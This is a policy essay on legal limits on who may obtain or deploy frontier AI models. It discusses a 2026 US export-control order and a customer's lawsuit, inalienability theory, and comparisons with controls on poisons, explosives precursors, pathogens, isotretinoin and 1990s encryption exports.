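# Legal limits on who may obtain or deploy frontier AI models

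## Why the law sometimes blocks a sale that both sides want

An access limit on an AI model is a rule that bars people from using the model, or sets conditions on their use, according to who they are. It differs from a rule about what the model may do, such as a ban on writing malicious code for anyone. In 2025 and 2026, governments and AI companies placed access limits on frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Some limits favoured vetted security teams, while others excluded foreign nationals, Chinese-controlled firms or children. Under such limits, a third party can block a sale that both seller and buyer want. Lawyers and economists have long argued over when the state may block a sale, but they have mostly discussed sales of land, kidneys and guns.

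Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for attorneys. It relied on Fable 5, a frontier model from the US company Anthropic, and had a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to its legal complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, from every foreign national, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers the same day. Legion's software team includes people who work from Canada. The company sued the government on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

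A plaintiff who wants an urgent court order has to plead irreparable harm, so Legion's claim of such harm deserves some skepticism. But it is hard to dispute that Legion wanted the model, Anthropic had licensed it, and the supply stopped because the state intervened. Anthropic stayed out of the lawsuit and thanked the administration for working towards a solution. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a reason for suing beyond the firm's own losses, asking what would keep the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

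### What consent settles

Courts ordinarily ask little about a bargain between competent adults. Suppose a model saves a firm $10,000 a month in programmers' time and costs the provider $2,000 a month to supply. Both companies gain at any price between those two figures, and no official needs to know either one. The parties understand their own needs better than a regulator would, and a party that misjudges the deal bears the loss itself. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that most versions of economic efficiency rest on the same premise, that individuals know best what is best for them. People who agreed to a risk also have less moral ground to complain when it comes about.

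Consent binds only the people who give it. Legion and Anthropic can agree on who pays if the model writes faulty code, but they cannot require a hospital to accept an intrusion that another customer carries out with the model's help, because the hospital didn't sign their contract and received nothing under it.

In theory, the outsiders whom a sale would harm could pay the seller to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would lose by the sale and might together offer the landowner enough to turn the polluter down. In practice, each neighbour hopes the others will pay, and it costs money to find out who stands to lose what, so nobody makes the offer. When the sale is of a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, the outsiders are everyone who runs that software, and most of them will never hear of the sale.

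### Three rules for protecting an entitlement

Calabresi and Melamed start from the entitlement, which is the law's way of settling a conflict of interests. If one person wants to make noise and another wants silence, the state has to favour one of them. It must then decide how to protect the winner's entitlement and whether the winner may sell it. Their article sets out three rules for this second decision, and much of the later writing on the subject uses their vocabulary.

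Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Anthropic's control over an earlier model, Mythos, fits this description. The company unveiled Mythos in April 2026, judged it too dangerous for wide release and let a limited group of companies test it. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group of unauthorised users gained access on the day of the announcement. Those users took access that Anthropic had not agreed to sell them, which a property rule is meant to prevent.

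A liability rule lets someone damage or take the entitlement without asking if they pay a sum set by a court or another public body. This is roughly the hospital's position, since it cannot veto the release of a model but may sue if the release leads to its injury. Such suits matter more in the United States than they otherwise might, because the country does little to regulate AI developers in advance. The common law of torts, the judge-made law of compensation for wrongful injury, fills much of the gap. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for these claims. Under negligence, however, a developer that took reasonable care owes the hospital nothing.

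An inalienability rule forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The usual examples are rules against selling votes and kidneys. The June 2026 order is an AI example because it barred Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 to Legion's Canadian developers at any price without the government's permission.

The law can restrict a sale but still permit it under some conditions. Calabresi and Melamed observed that most entitlements are mixed. Taney's house falls under a property rule when a neighbour wants to buy it and under a liability rule when the government takes it for a road, but nobody can buy it from Taney when he is drunk. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) lists several alternatives to a full ban. The law can allow transfers only to certain recipients, as when it lets people donate organs only to relatives. It can also require prior government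 approval or set a minimum price. The paper proposes allowing the sale but giving the seller a right to cancel it later, which the seller cannot sign away. A surrogate mother, for instance, could accept a market fee and still change her mind up to some fixed point, returning the money and owing nothing more. This would give the buyer a strong reason to explain the arrangement fully at the start, since a late change of mind hurts the buyer most.

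Fennell's *Adjusting Alienability* argues that the right to transfer a thing is adjustable and is not a "binary switch". Most writing about inalienability concerns organs, babies and votes, which many people think should never be on the market. Fennell studies ordinary commercial goods, a category that includes a software licence for a law-technology firm. Any restriction on such goods has what Fennell calls blocking costs, because it may keep the thing from the person who would make the best use of it. Some restrictions have low blocking costs because of whom they discourage. A ban on resale, for example, mainly deters buyers who want only to pass the thing on. A clause forbidding customers to resell their accounts would not have harmed Legion, but it would ruin the business of a front company that buys accounts for someone the provider would have refused.

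The resale clause and the June order both restrict a transaction, but in different ways. In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights*, Susan Rose-Ackerman (1985) distinguished limits on who may hold an entitlement, how the holder may use it, and how the holder may transfer it. A requirement that only licensed security firms may use a model limits who may hold the entitlement. A ban on using the model to attack computers limits its use, and the resale clause limits its transfer.

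Access limits mainly restrict who may hold a model rather than how it is used. A provider can apply them quickly, by checking a passport or a company register before anything has gone wrong. But they are crude, because they use nationality or ownership as a proxy for conduct that nobody has yet observed. They will therefore refuse harmless applicants and admit some dangerous ones. Rose-Ackerman called inalienability rules "second-best responses to various kinds of market failures", a phrase that Fennell quotes with approval. If rules about use were easy to enforce, there would be much less reason to restrict who may hold a model.

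### What a customer actually holds

Legion had hosted access to Fable 5, which means its programmers sent prompts over the internet to a model that stayed under Anthropic's control and received answers. Anthropic never gave Legion the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run a model without the provider. A provider of hosted access can refuse users, watch what they do and cut them off, which is how Fable 5 disappeared worldwide within a day. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable control, because anyone may download the weights and no company or ministry can recall the copies.

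Hosted access resembles the revocable sale that Porat and Sugarman recommend, but they give the power to cancel to the seller, for the seller's protection. In June 2026 the government used that power to override both the seller and the buyer.

The effect of a limit also depends on which party it applies to. Anthropic is a provider, which develops and supplies a model. Legion is a deployer, which uses the model in a product, and attorneys use that product. A rule about "the user" could therefore refer to Legion or to the attorneys. Legion is an American company, so a rule based only on the contracting party's nationality would not have restricted it, but the June order was based on the nationality of the people who used the model.

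The legal instrument in that case was export control, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be sent to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for civilian items and for items with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives "export" two main meanings. The first is shipping or transmitting an item out of the country. The second is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. This second meaning excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people cannot easily read.

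Suppose a Canadian engineer and a Chinese engineer work in the same laboratory in Texas, and a chip design needs a licence for China but not for Canada. Their employer may show the design to the Canadian engineer at once but must apply for a licence before showing it to the Chinese engineer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that a company must apply when it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's country would need a licence.

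These rules fit weights far better than prompts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* says a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when somebody passes on such material in speech or writing. A foreign engineer who copies a model's weights has plainly received something, but a customer who sends a prompt sees only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Legion's Canadian developers fall outside the deemed-export rule in any case because they work in Canada. For them, the issue is whether sending an answer across the border amounts to sending the model.

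### Four grounds for overriding consent

Legal authority to block a sale does not by itself justify blocking it. The reasons given by Calabresi and Melamed and by Porat and Sugarman include the fear that a market in bodies degrades the sellers, but that fear has little bearing on a software licence. Four of their other reasons apply to AI models: harm to third parties, defective consent, paternalism and fair distribution.

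Harm to third parties is the strongest reason to block a sale, because it is the only one that the parties' agreement cannot resolve. Even so, the law can sometimes tax the sale instead of banning it. Calabresi and Melamed consider a tax on land sales to polluters, equal to the damage that the neighbours can expect. The sale then goes ahead only if its value to the parties exceeds the harm to everyone else. They prefer a ban where the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, because the expense of calculating it would be wasted. They also allow for a ban where the harm cannot be valued objectively.

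A flat tax on model access would also be hard to set, because the expected damage from one more customer might be close to nothing for a firm that drafts legal documents and enormous for a ransomware gang. The same tax would be far too high for the firm and far too low for the gang. The best argument for considering identity is that the regulator needs to tell such customers apart, but this only works if the trait in question separates risky customers from safe ones. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem with the sale of poisons, which honest buyers need and murderers also want.

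Outsiders can also lose when a sale does not happen. Mythos can reportedly detect vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. A company that uses such a model to find and repair a flaw in common software protects millions of people who are not its customers. Ramakrishnan favours negligence over stricter forms of liability partly because it takes better account of such benefits to strangers. A case for an access limit has to count these benefits too. The polluter in the 1972 article was an easy case because avoiding the pollution was clearly cheaper than paying for it. The comparison is seldom that clear in advance for a tool that helps both attackers and defenders.

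Consent is defective when a party was drunk, deceived or under pressure, or did not understand what they were signing. Blocking a sale on this ground is compatible with respect for free choice, because it corrects a choice that went wrong. Its natural remedies, better information or a period in which the weaker party may withdraw, are mild. Defective consent seldom justifies barring a business from buying a model, and nothing in the reports of Legion's purchase suggests that either side misunderstood it. The seller's consent can also be defective. A provider that believes it is dealing with a Singapore software house, but is dealing with a shell for a customer it would have refused, has not agreed to the real transaction. Identity checks protect the provider's consent in that case. They enforce the provider's own choice of customers and give the state no reason to replace that choice.

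Paternalism goes further and limits people's choices for their own good. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish it from self-paternalism, in which people limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast to resist a temptation he foresaw. A person who asks a service to lock them out after midnight is doing the same. True paternalism rests on the belief that other people know better than the chooser, and their main example is the many activities that the law closes to minors. Limits on children are easier to accept because, as they note, the final judge of a child's welfare may be the adult that child becomes, who was once too young to choose such limits. This reasoning does not apply to a company with a legal department. If officials think that a firm is spending too much on a model, or relying on it too heavily, the firm can find that out for itself and bear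 the loss.

Fair distribution is the hardest of the four reasons to assess, because every ban on a sale makes some people richer and others poorer, whatever its purpose. Calabresi and Melamed note, for example, that a ban on selling babies benefits couples who adopt without paying. The state can legitimately block a sale to share a scarce thing more fairly, if it says so openly. But Calabresi and Melamed warn that a respectable reason may hide a transfer to a group that nobody would otherwise choose to benefit. They give the example of zoning that preserves open space on the ground that it will make the poor happier, but also raises the price of suburban houses.

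The grounds for blocking a sale can be hard to tell apart, as a dispute over Mythos shows. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that in late April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 companies and organisations access to the model. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration was balancing innovation and security. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the capacity concern, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

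If the unnamed sources were right, the objection was at least partly that computing time was scarce and the government wanted priority. That could be a good reason, but it requires evidence about capacity, whereas a security objection requires evidence about the 70 applicants. An obvious alternative would be for the government to pay for reserved capacity. Outsiders cannot judge the decision until they know the real reason for it. Whether or not anyone intended it, the refusal benefited the organisations that already had access, because they kept a tool that others could not buy.

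### Why not punish the harm instead

*Why Restrain Alienation?* (Richard Epstein, 1985) raises the objection that the sale itself hurts nobody. If a buyer later uses a gun, a drug or a model to injure someone, the law can punish that buyer and order compensation without keeping the product from the harmless majority, as a restraint on sales would.

Epstein argued that a restraint on sale can be "a substitute for direct remedies for misuse" (quoted in Fennell) when those remedies are costly and uncertain. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe two ways that direct remedies fail in tort law. With a "disappearing defendant", nobody brings the injurer to court. With a "judgment proof" injurer, the court orders damages that the injurer cannot pay.

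Shavell (2005) explains the incentives behind the second problem. People who must pay for all the harm they cause engage in an activity only if its benefit to them exceeds the expected harm, and they take the right amount of care. If their assets are smaller than the possible harm, they engage in the activity too often, because others would bear any loss beyond those assets. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages they could not otherwise be made to pay.

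The two failures multiply, because the sum a wrongdoer should expect to pay is the chance of being identified and successfully sued, times the damages or the wrongdoer's total assets, whichever is smaller. An attacker who has $1 million, causes $200 million of damage, and faces a one in ten chance of a successful suit should expect to pay $100,000, or one two-thousandth of the harm. Raising the damages to $400 million would not change that amount, because the attacker still has only $1 million. Criminal law does better here than tort law because prison can deter people who have no money, but a prosecutor still has to find and arrest the culprit. Both kinds of law do little to deter an attacker in a country that will not extradite.

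*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide between regulating in advance and imposing liability afterwards: how much the parties know compared with the authority, whether injurers can pay, whether they will face suit, and what each system costs to run. For large cyberattacks, injurers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit both favour regulation. Knowledge often favours liability, because a provider usually knows more about its model and customers than a ministry does. Administrative cost may also favour liability, because courts deal only with harm that happens, while a licensing office has to deal with every applicant.

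Liability also gives frontier AI developers who expect lawsuits a reason not to look too closely for dangers in their own models, and not to publish what they find, although society depends on them to do both. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability after the fact inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulation in advance. But that regulation would let government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate and reduce risks, so it concerns the conduct of the company that builds the model. A rule about which customers may buy the model needs a separate argument, because the failures of tort law do not automatically justify it.

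Those failures do not affect all customers equally. Legion has an address in San Jose, a contract with its provider and named developers. If one of them misused a hosted model, an investigator could start with the account. Legion's assets might still fall short of a very large loss, but Shavell discusses requiring minimum assets or liability insurance before engaging in the activity, a remedy that has nothing to do with nationality. This too would limit who may hold the product, and it could shut out small firms that would never have hurt anyone, but it would at least test whether customers can cover the harm they cause. The case for blocking a transfer in advance is much stronger for an anonymous buyer, or for anyone who wants the weights themselves, since the provider cannot see how a copy of the weights is used or switch it off. Identity matters less with hosted access, though it still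 matters because accounts can be stolen and employees can work for someone else.

### Five questions for any access limit

A claim that a model is dangerous is little help in deciding whether a particular customer should be refused it. That decision also depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who is excluded? The answer should cover the people whom the rule names and also those who lose access because the provider cannot, or will not, tell them apart.
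2. On what ground? Third-party harm, defective consent, paternalism and distribution call for different remedies, and an official who moves between them may be defending a decision made for some other reason.
3. Under what authority? A company may generally choose its customers under its own contracts. A government needs a statute that reaches the transaction, and a law written for shipments may not reach a prompt.
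4. On what evidence? The excluded group has to be riskier than the people who keep their access, and keeping the group out has to make the harm less likely. If its members can download an equivalent model elsewhere, the second part fails even where the first is true.
5. With what review? A refused customer needs to learn the reason, contest the facts and get a decision while it still matters. Legion's lawsuit came eleven days after it lost the model, in an industry where, by its own account, lost ground cannot be regained.

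## Licences and registers for buying poisons, explosives, pathogens and medicines

Legislators were deciding who may buy dangerous products long before AI models existed. Some laws make the seller keep a register of buyers. Others make the buyer apply for a licence first, or leave the decision to a professional such as a doctor. John Stuart Mill compared these methods in an 1859 passage on the sale of poisons and preferred the register.

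### Mill's case for a register

Mill, in *On Liberty*, objected to limits on the sale of poison because they restrict the buyer's freedom, not the seller's. If people used poison only for murder, the state could ban it, but people also want it for useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects them too. Mill was wary of preventive laws in general because almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so officials could use crime prevention to justify restricting almost any freedom.

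Mill therefore judged each precaution by how much it would burden an honest buyer. He thought a warning label imposed no burden, because no buyer could wish not to know that a substance is poisonous, but that a compulsory medical certificate imposed a heavy one, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses.

The register was a compromise that Mill took from the legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, who called the idea "preappointed evidence". The law already used it for contracts, which often need signatures and witnesses as proof in case the parties later disagree. A seller of poison would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. The process would take an honest buyer a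 few minutes and create a record that could lead to a murderer's arrest.

Mill also accepted restrictions on individuals based on their past conduct. He thought the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but could penalise someone for getting drunk if they had already been convicted of violence while drunk.

### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union let member states keep a register of this kind for chemicals that can be used in home-made bombs, but later abandoned the option. Many of these chemicals, called explosives precursors, are also ingredients of disinfectants, fuels and pesticides. Under the first EU regulation, which applied from September 2014, each member state could ban private buyers, license them or register their purchases. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people planning suicide attacks were willing to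 give shops their real names. After attacks, investigators reportedly found many cases in which the terrorists had registered purchases in several places under their true identities. The police also could not use the register to detect a plot if they did not get the lists in time. The Commission withheld details of attacks on security grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how many such cases there were.

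Mill assumed that a poisoner would hope to avoid being caught. A register does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and it can help prevent the attack only if someone reads the entries in time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021, dropped registration as an option for private buyers. It bars members of the general public, defined as anyone acting outside their trade, business or profession, from acquiring, possessing or using restricted precursors above set concentrations. A chemist may therefore handle a substance at work that they may not keep at home.

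Under the European Union's limits, anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at a concentration of up to 12 per cent. Between 12 and 35 per cent, a private buyer needs a licence, which member states may choose not to offer. Above 35 per cent, no private buyer may have it. The European Union explains in the preamble that above the upper limits the risk outweighs the "negligible legitimate use", because weaker solutions or other products can do the same job. For some substances, including ammonium nitrate above its limit, member states cannot license private buyers.

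An authority that issues licences must consider in particular whether the applicant needs the substance for a legitimate use, whether a weaker or different product would do, the applicant's background, and how the applicant will store the substance. The background check includes criminal convictions anywhere in the Union, and other member states have ten working days to answer a request for conviction records. The authority must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. It may charge no more than the cost of processing the application. The regulation guarantees an appeal but sets no deadline for the original decision, so an applicant could wait a long time for a decision to appeal against.

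The first EU regulation left the licensing criteria to the member states. According to the European Commission, some granted licences by default, while others granted them only when they had a reason to. Common criteria have reduced that difference, but access still depends on where the buyer lives. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists licences for four substances in Sweden and one in Portugal, and prohibitions in France, Italy and Poland.

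Professionals need no licence, and the rules for them closely resemble Mill's register. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the nature of the business, its registration number and the intended use, then judge whether that use fits the business. An order for fertiliser should pass easily if it comes from a farmer, but not if it comes from a hairdresser. The seller need not repeat the process for a customer checked within the past year unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

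Mill's register did not require sellers to tell anyone about a purchase. The EU rules require shops and online marketplaces to report a suspicious purchase, or an attempted one, within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the substance is for, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The duty also covers common products such as acetone, which anyone may still buy. In 2015, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt.

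There is little evidence on how well these controls work. The Commission's 2018 assessment evaluated the older regulation using reports from national authorities, interviews, surveys and a public consultation with 83 responses. Fewer precursors were on the market after the rules took effect, and some countries reported a significant fall in police cases involving them. But the assessment had no comparison group, and deaths from attacks with explosives rose sharply in 2015 and 2016. A few large attacks can account for much of such a rise, so it does not prove that the rules failed.

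The assessment gave more detail on how attackers got round the rules. Some falsely claimed to be professional users, and others bought online or spread their purchases over time to avoid being reported. In the consultation, 24 per cent of respondents said a physical shop had asked them to show a professional purpose, but only 15 per cent said an online seller had. The 2019 regulation extended the rules to online marketplaces and required the European Commission to evaluate the results by February 2026. That evaluation was still under way in November 2025, though the Commission had already promised in *ProtectEU* (2025) to propose a revised regulation in 2026.

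The controls also burden honest private buyers. Depending on the substance, between 18 and 45 per cent of respondents said it had no effective unrestricted substitute. Some people had to find other materials for their hobbies, at extra expense.

Britain is stricter in some respects. According to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, applicants undergo criminal record and health checks, and are automatically refused, without a refund, if a safer alternative exists. The department's *Frequently asked questions* states that applicants must declare every conviction, even old ones the law otherwise treats as spent.

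A list of controlled substances can also leave gaps, as it did in Britain. The 2024 Southport knife attacker had bought castor beans online to make the poison ricin. Ricin was already strictly controlled, but shops could sell the beans for gardening and decoration. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports a government proposal to make it a crime to sell them to a private buyer who has no licence. This would close one gap, but gardeners would have to apply to the Home Office for a licence to buy the beans.

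### Pathogens in American laboratories

US controls on dangerous pathogens began after Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland culture collection in 1995. He was convicted only of wire fraud, because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. Congress restricted transfers in 1996. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it passed two more laws that also restricted possession.

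The resulting select agent programme covers a published list of pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together and review the list every two years. A laboratory must register, name an official responsible for compliance, and satisfy inspectors about its security and containment. Each person who will have access then needs separate approval, after the FBI checks criminal, immigration and other databases. Even at a registered university, a new member of staff must therefore wait for clearance before starting work.

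Federal law names the categories of "restricted person" who may not have access:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- fugitives from justice and unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- people whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution;
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
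- foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, and nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents;
- members and agents of terrorist organisations.

Officials may also refuse someone whom they reasonably suspect of links to terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Most of the listed categories concern something the person has done, though often something unrelated to pathogens. An old fraud conviction, for example, excludes a scientist just as a conviction for violence does. The rule on nationals of listed states, however, bars even an Iranian doctoral student with a clean record. Proof that the student is harmless would not lift the bar, but permanent residency or a change of nationality would. Listing the criteria has the advantage that applicants know them beforehand and officials cannot quietly add others.

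Such a list can also miss an attacker who has a legitimate need for the material, and the anthrax letters may be an example. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an established expert of the kind a licensing office is set up to approve. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

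Biological attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show how many the programme has prevented, but its effect on research is easier to study. In 2010, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues examined publications on two regulated agents, anthrax and Ebola, from before and after the new laws, using research on another bacterium, Klebsiella pneumoniae, as a control. The number of anthrax and Ebola papers and authors grew after 2002, but authors left the field more often than in the control group. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding. The laws probably do not account for the whole increase in cost, because the government also greatly increased biodefence funding after 2001, and a field that grows so quickly may spend money less efficiently.

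Licensing laws can spare researchers some of this cost. A draft EU law on chemicals used to make illegal drugs offers lower fees to small businesses and possible waivers for some public-interest research bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*.

### Isotretinoin and the iPLEDGE programme

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Since 2006, US patients have been able to get it only through iPLEDGE, a programme that the manufacturers run and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. Its main aim is to protect a future child, who has no say in the prescription, though it also limits adults' own choices.

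The prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient must all enrol. Under the original rules, the patient could not get the drug if any of them missed a step. A patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting and another every month. She also had to use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, and answer monthly questions about the risks. The prescriber entered the test result in a central database. The pharmacist needed an authorisation from that database before dispensing, and could dispense no more than 30 days' supply, within seven days of the test.

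iPLEDGE's checks are about as strict as checks on an ordinary prescription can be, yet its best-known evaluation found little effect. In 2011, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues compared fetal exposures before and after iPLEDGE began at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which could follow its patients' records because it provides both insurance and care. They found 29 fetal exposures in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses before iPLEDGE and 2.67 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

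The study tested the extra value of the central database and its lockouts over an earlier programme, which also called for pregnancy tests but relied on a sticker that the doctor put on the prescription. Its result therefore does not show that controls on isotretinoin are useless. With only 29 exposures, the study could also have missed a real reduction of a third.

National figures are harder to interpret. In 2019, Tkachenko and colleagues counted 6,740 pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment that were reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE started, and later settled at between 218 and 310 a year. The FDA's database does not record how many people took the drug, so the decline might reflect fewer pregnancies, fewer prescriptions or changes in reporting. Still, hundreds of reports a year show that the checks did not solve the main difficulty,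 which is that iPLEDGE can record a patient's answers about contraception but cannot confirm that she uses it.

The programme's burdens are much easier to see. A patient who missed the first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before trying again. Patients who could not become pregnant still needed monthly confirmation from their prescriber. When the programme moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment. In 2023, the FDA told the manufacturers to remove the 19-day wait, allow some home pregnancy tests and reduce the paperwork for patients who cannot become pregnant.

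### Registers, licences and gatekeepers compared

The three regimes also differ in their procedures.

| | Explosives precursors (EU) | Select agents (US) | Isotretinoin (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national authority for private buyers; the seller for professionals | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | The prescriber and pharmacist, through the manufacturers' database |
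| How long approval lasts | Up to three years | Up to three years | One supply of up to 30 days |
| Appeal | To a body under national law | In writing, within 30 days for a laboratory or 180 days for an individual | No formal appeal for patients |
| Records | The seller keeps them for 18 months | The laboratory keeps them for three years | The database holds test results and authorisations |
| Penalties | Each member state sets its own | Up to ten years in prison for a restricted person who possesses an agent, or five for possession without registration | Manufacturers can shut out prescribers and pharmacies; the FDA can fine manufacturers |

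Mill liked registers because they exclude almost nobody, but a register only works if buyers fear being caught or somebody reads it in time. A licence can stop a dangerous buyer beforehand, but only if the authority's checks reveal the danger. Doctors and pharmacists know more about the individual than a licensing office does, but their checks can interrupt a treatment every month. On the available evidence, the duty to report a suspicious purchase at once may be the most useful safeguard, and it is one of the cheapest. One foiled attack in Frankfurt is weak support for that view, but it is at least a case where a specific control contributed to a known result.

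### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Chemicals and pathogens are physical goods. A seller can weigh them, a buyer uses them up or has to store them, and the police can seize them. An unusually large order is a warning sign. An AI model's weights have none of these properties, because a copy costs almost nothing and never runs out, so revoking a licence to hold them would achieve little.

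Hosted access is closer to Mill's register, but it allows a better check on use. A chemist learns what the buyer claims to want the poison for but doesn't see how it is used, while a provider can compare the customer's stated purpose with what the customer asks the model to do. This check intrudes more on privacy, because an entry in a poison register is one line, while the logs of a law firm's model might contain its clients' secrets.

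Asking buyers about their purpose works less well for a general-purpose model. An official can ask why someone needs 30 per cent hydrogen peroxide and whether 12 per cent would do. Legion LegalTech could truthfully say that it wanted Fable 5 to write software for attorneys, but that would rule out very little because the same model can do thousands of other things. A model is also harder to dilute than a chemical. AI companies can offer the public a more restricted model and vetted customers a stronger one, but no equivalent of a concentration limit separates a defender's use from an attacker's.

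AI also has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, who is professionally trained, can lose their licence and has a test result to rely on. The company that sells access usually vets customers itself, and it earns money from each one it accepts.

Lists of controlled items are also slow to change. The select agent list comes up for review every two years, and the Commission still cannot add a chemical to the EU's banned list without new legislation. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rule that names particular models would soon be out of date. Approval of a person or organisation could last longer. Laboratory staff, for example, do not need a new FBI check for every experiment.

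The European Union has an emergency procedure that would transfer to AI fairly well. A member state with reasonable grounds to think an unlisted chemical could be used in a bomb may restrict it straight away. The state must immediately give its reasons to the Commission and the other member states. Over the next 60 days, the Commission may find the restriction unjustified and order the state to change or withdraw it.

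## Export controls on encryption and the free speech objection

In the 1990s the United States tried to license the export of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials treated strong encryption as a weapon, but unlike a chemical, the software could be copied and sent abroad in seconds. Two academics who wanted to publish encryption programs sued, arguing that computer code is speech. Critics of access limits on AI models made the same argument in 2026.

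### A licence to publish code

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, two short programs and instructions in English, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" all three, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). He sued in February 1995. A few months later, officials said that the paper needed no licence but that the programs and instructions still did.

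Bernstein's Snuffle code was partly a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input into a short output of fixed size and help people check whether a file has changed. Bernstein showed that anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, so controlling only encryption made little sense. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

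The government defended the controls as a way to prevent harm to third parties. A State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence. This concern was serious and didn't depend on any dislike of Bernstein's ideas.

In 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed BIS. Under the Commerce rules, "export" included posting a program on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took steps to keep them out. Exporters needed a licence to send code abroad on a floppy disk but not to send the same code in print.

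In 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software (*Junger v. Daley*, 6th Cir. 2000). The printed code was still usable abroad, since a foreign intelligence service could have bought the book and typed it in.

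### Prior restraint and its safeguards

A prior restraint bans speech before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such bans. People who need an official's permission to speak may censor themselves to stay on good terms with that official, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal had a proper reason. The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that software vendors kept quiet about their dissatisfaction with the export rules because they depended on the officials who administered those rules.

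A licensing scheme for speech can still be lawful, but the licensing official must apply clear standards, decide within a short fixed period, and face prompt review by a court. The time limit and the court review come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. *Freedman* also required the censor to go to court and prove that a ban was justified, but judges disagree about whether this requirement applies to every licence.

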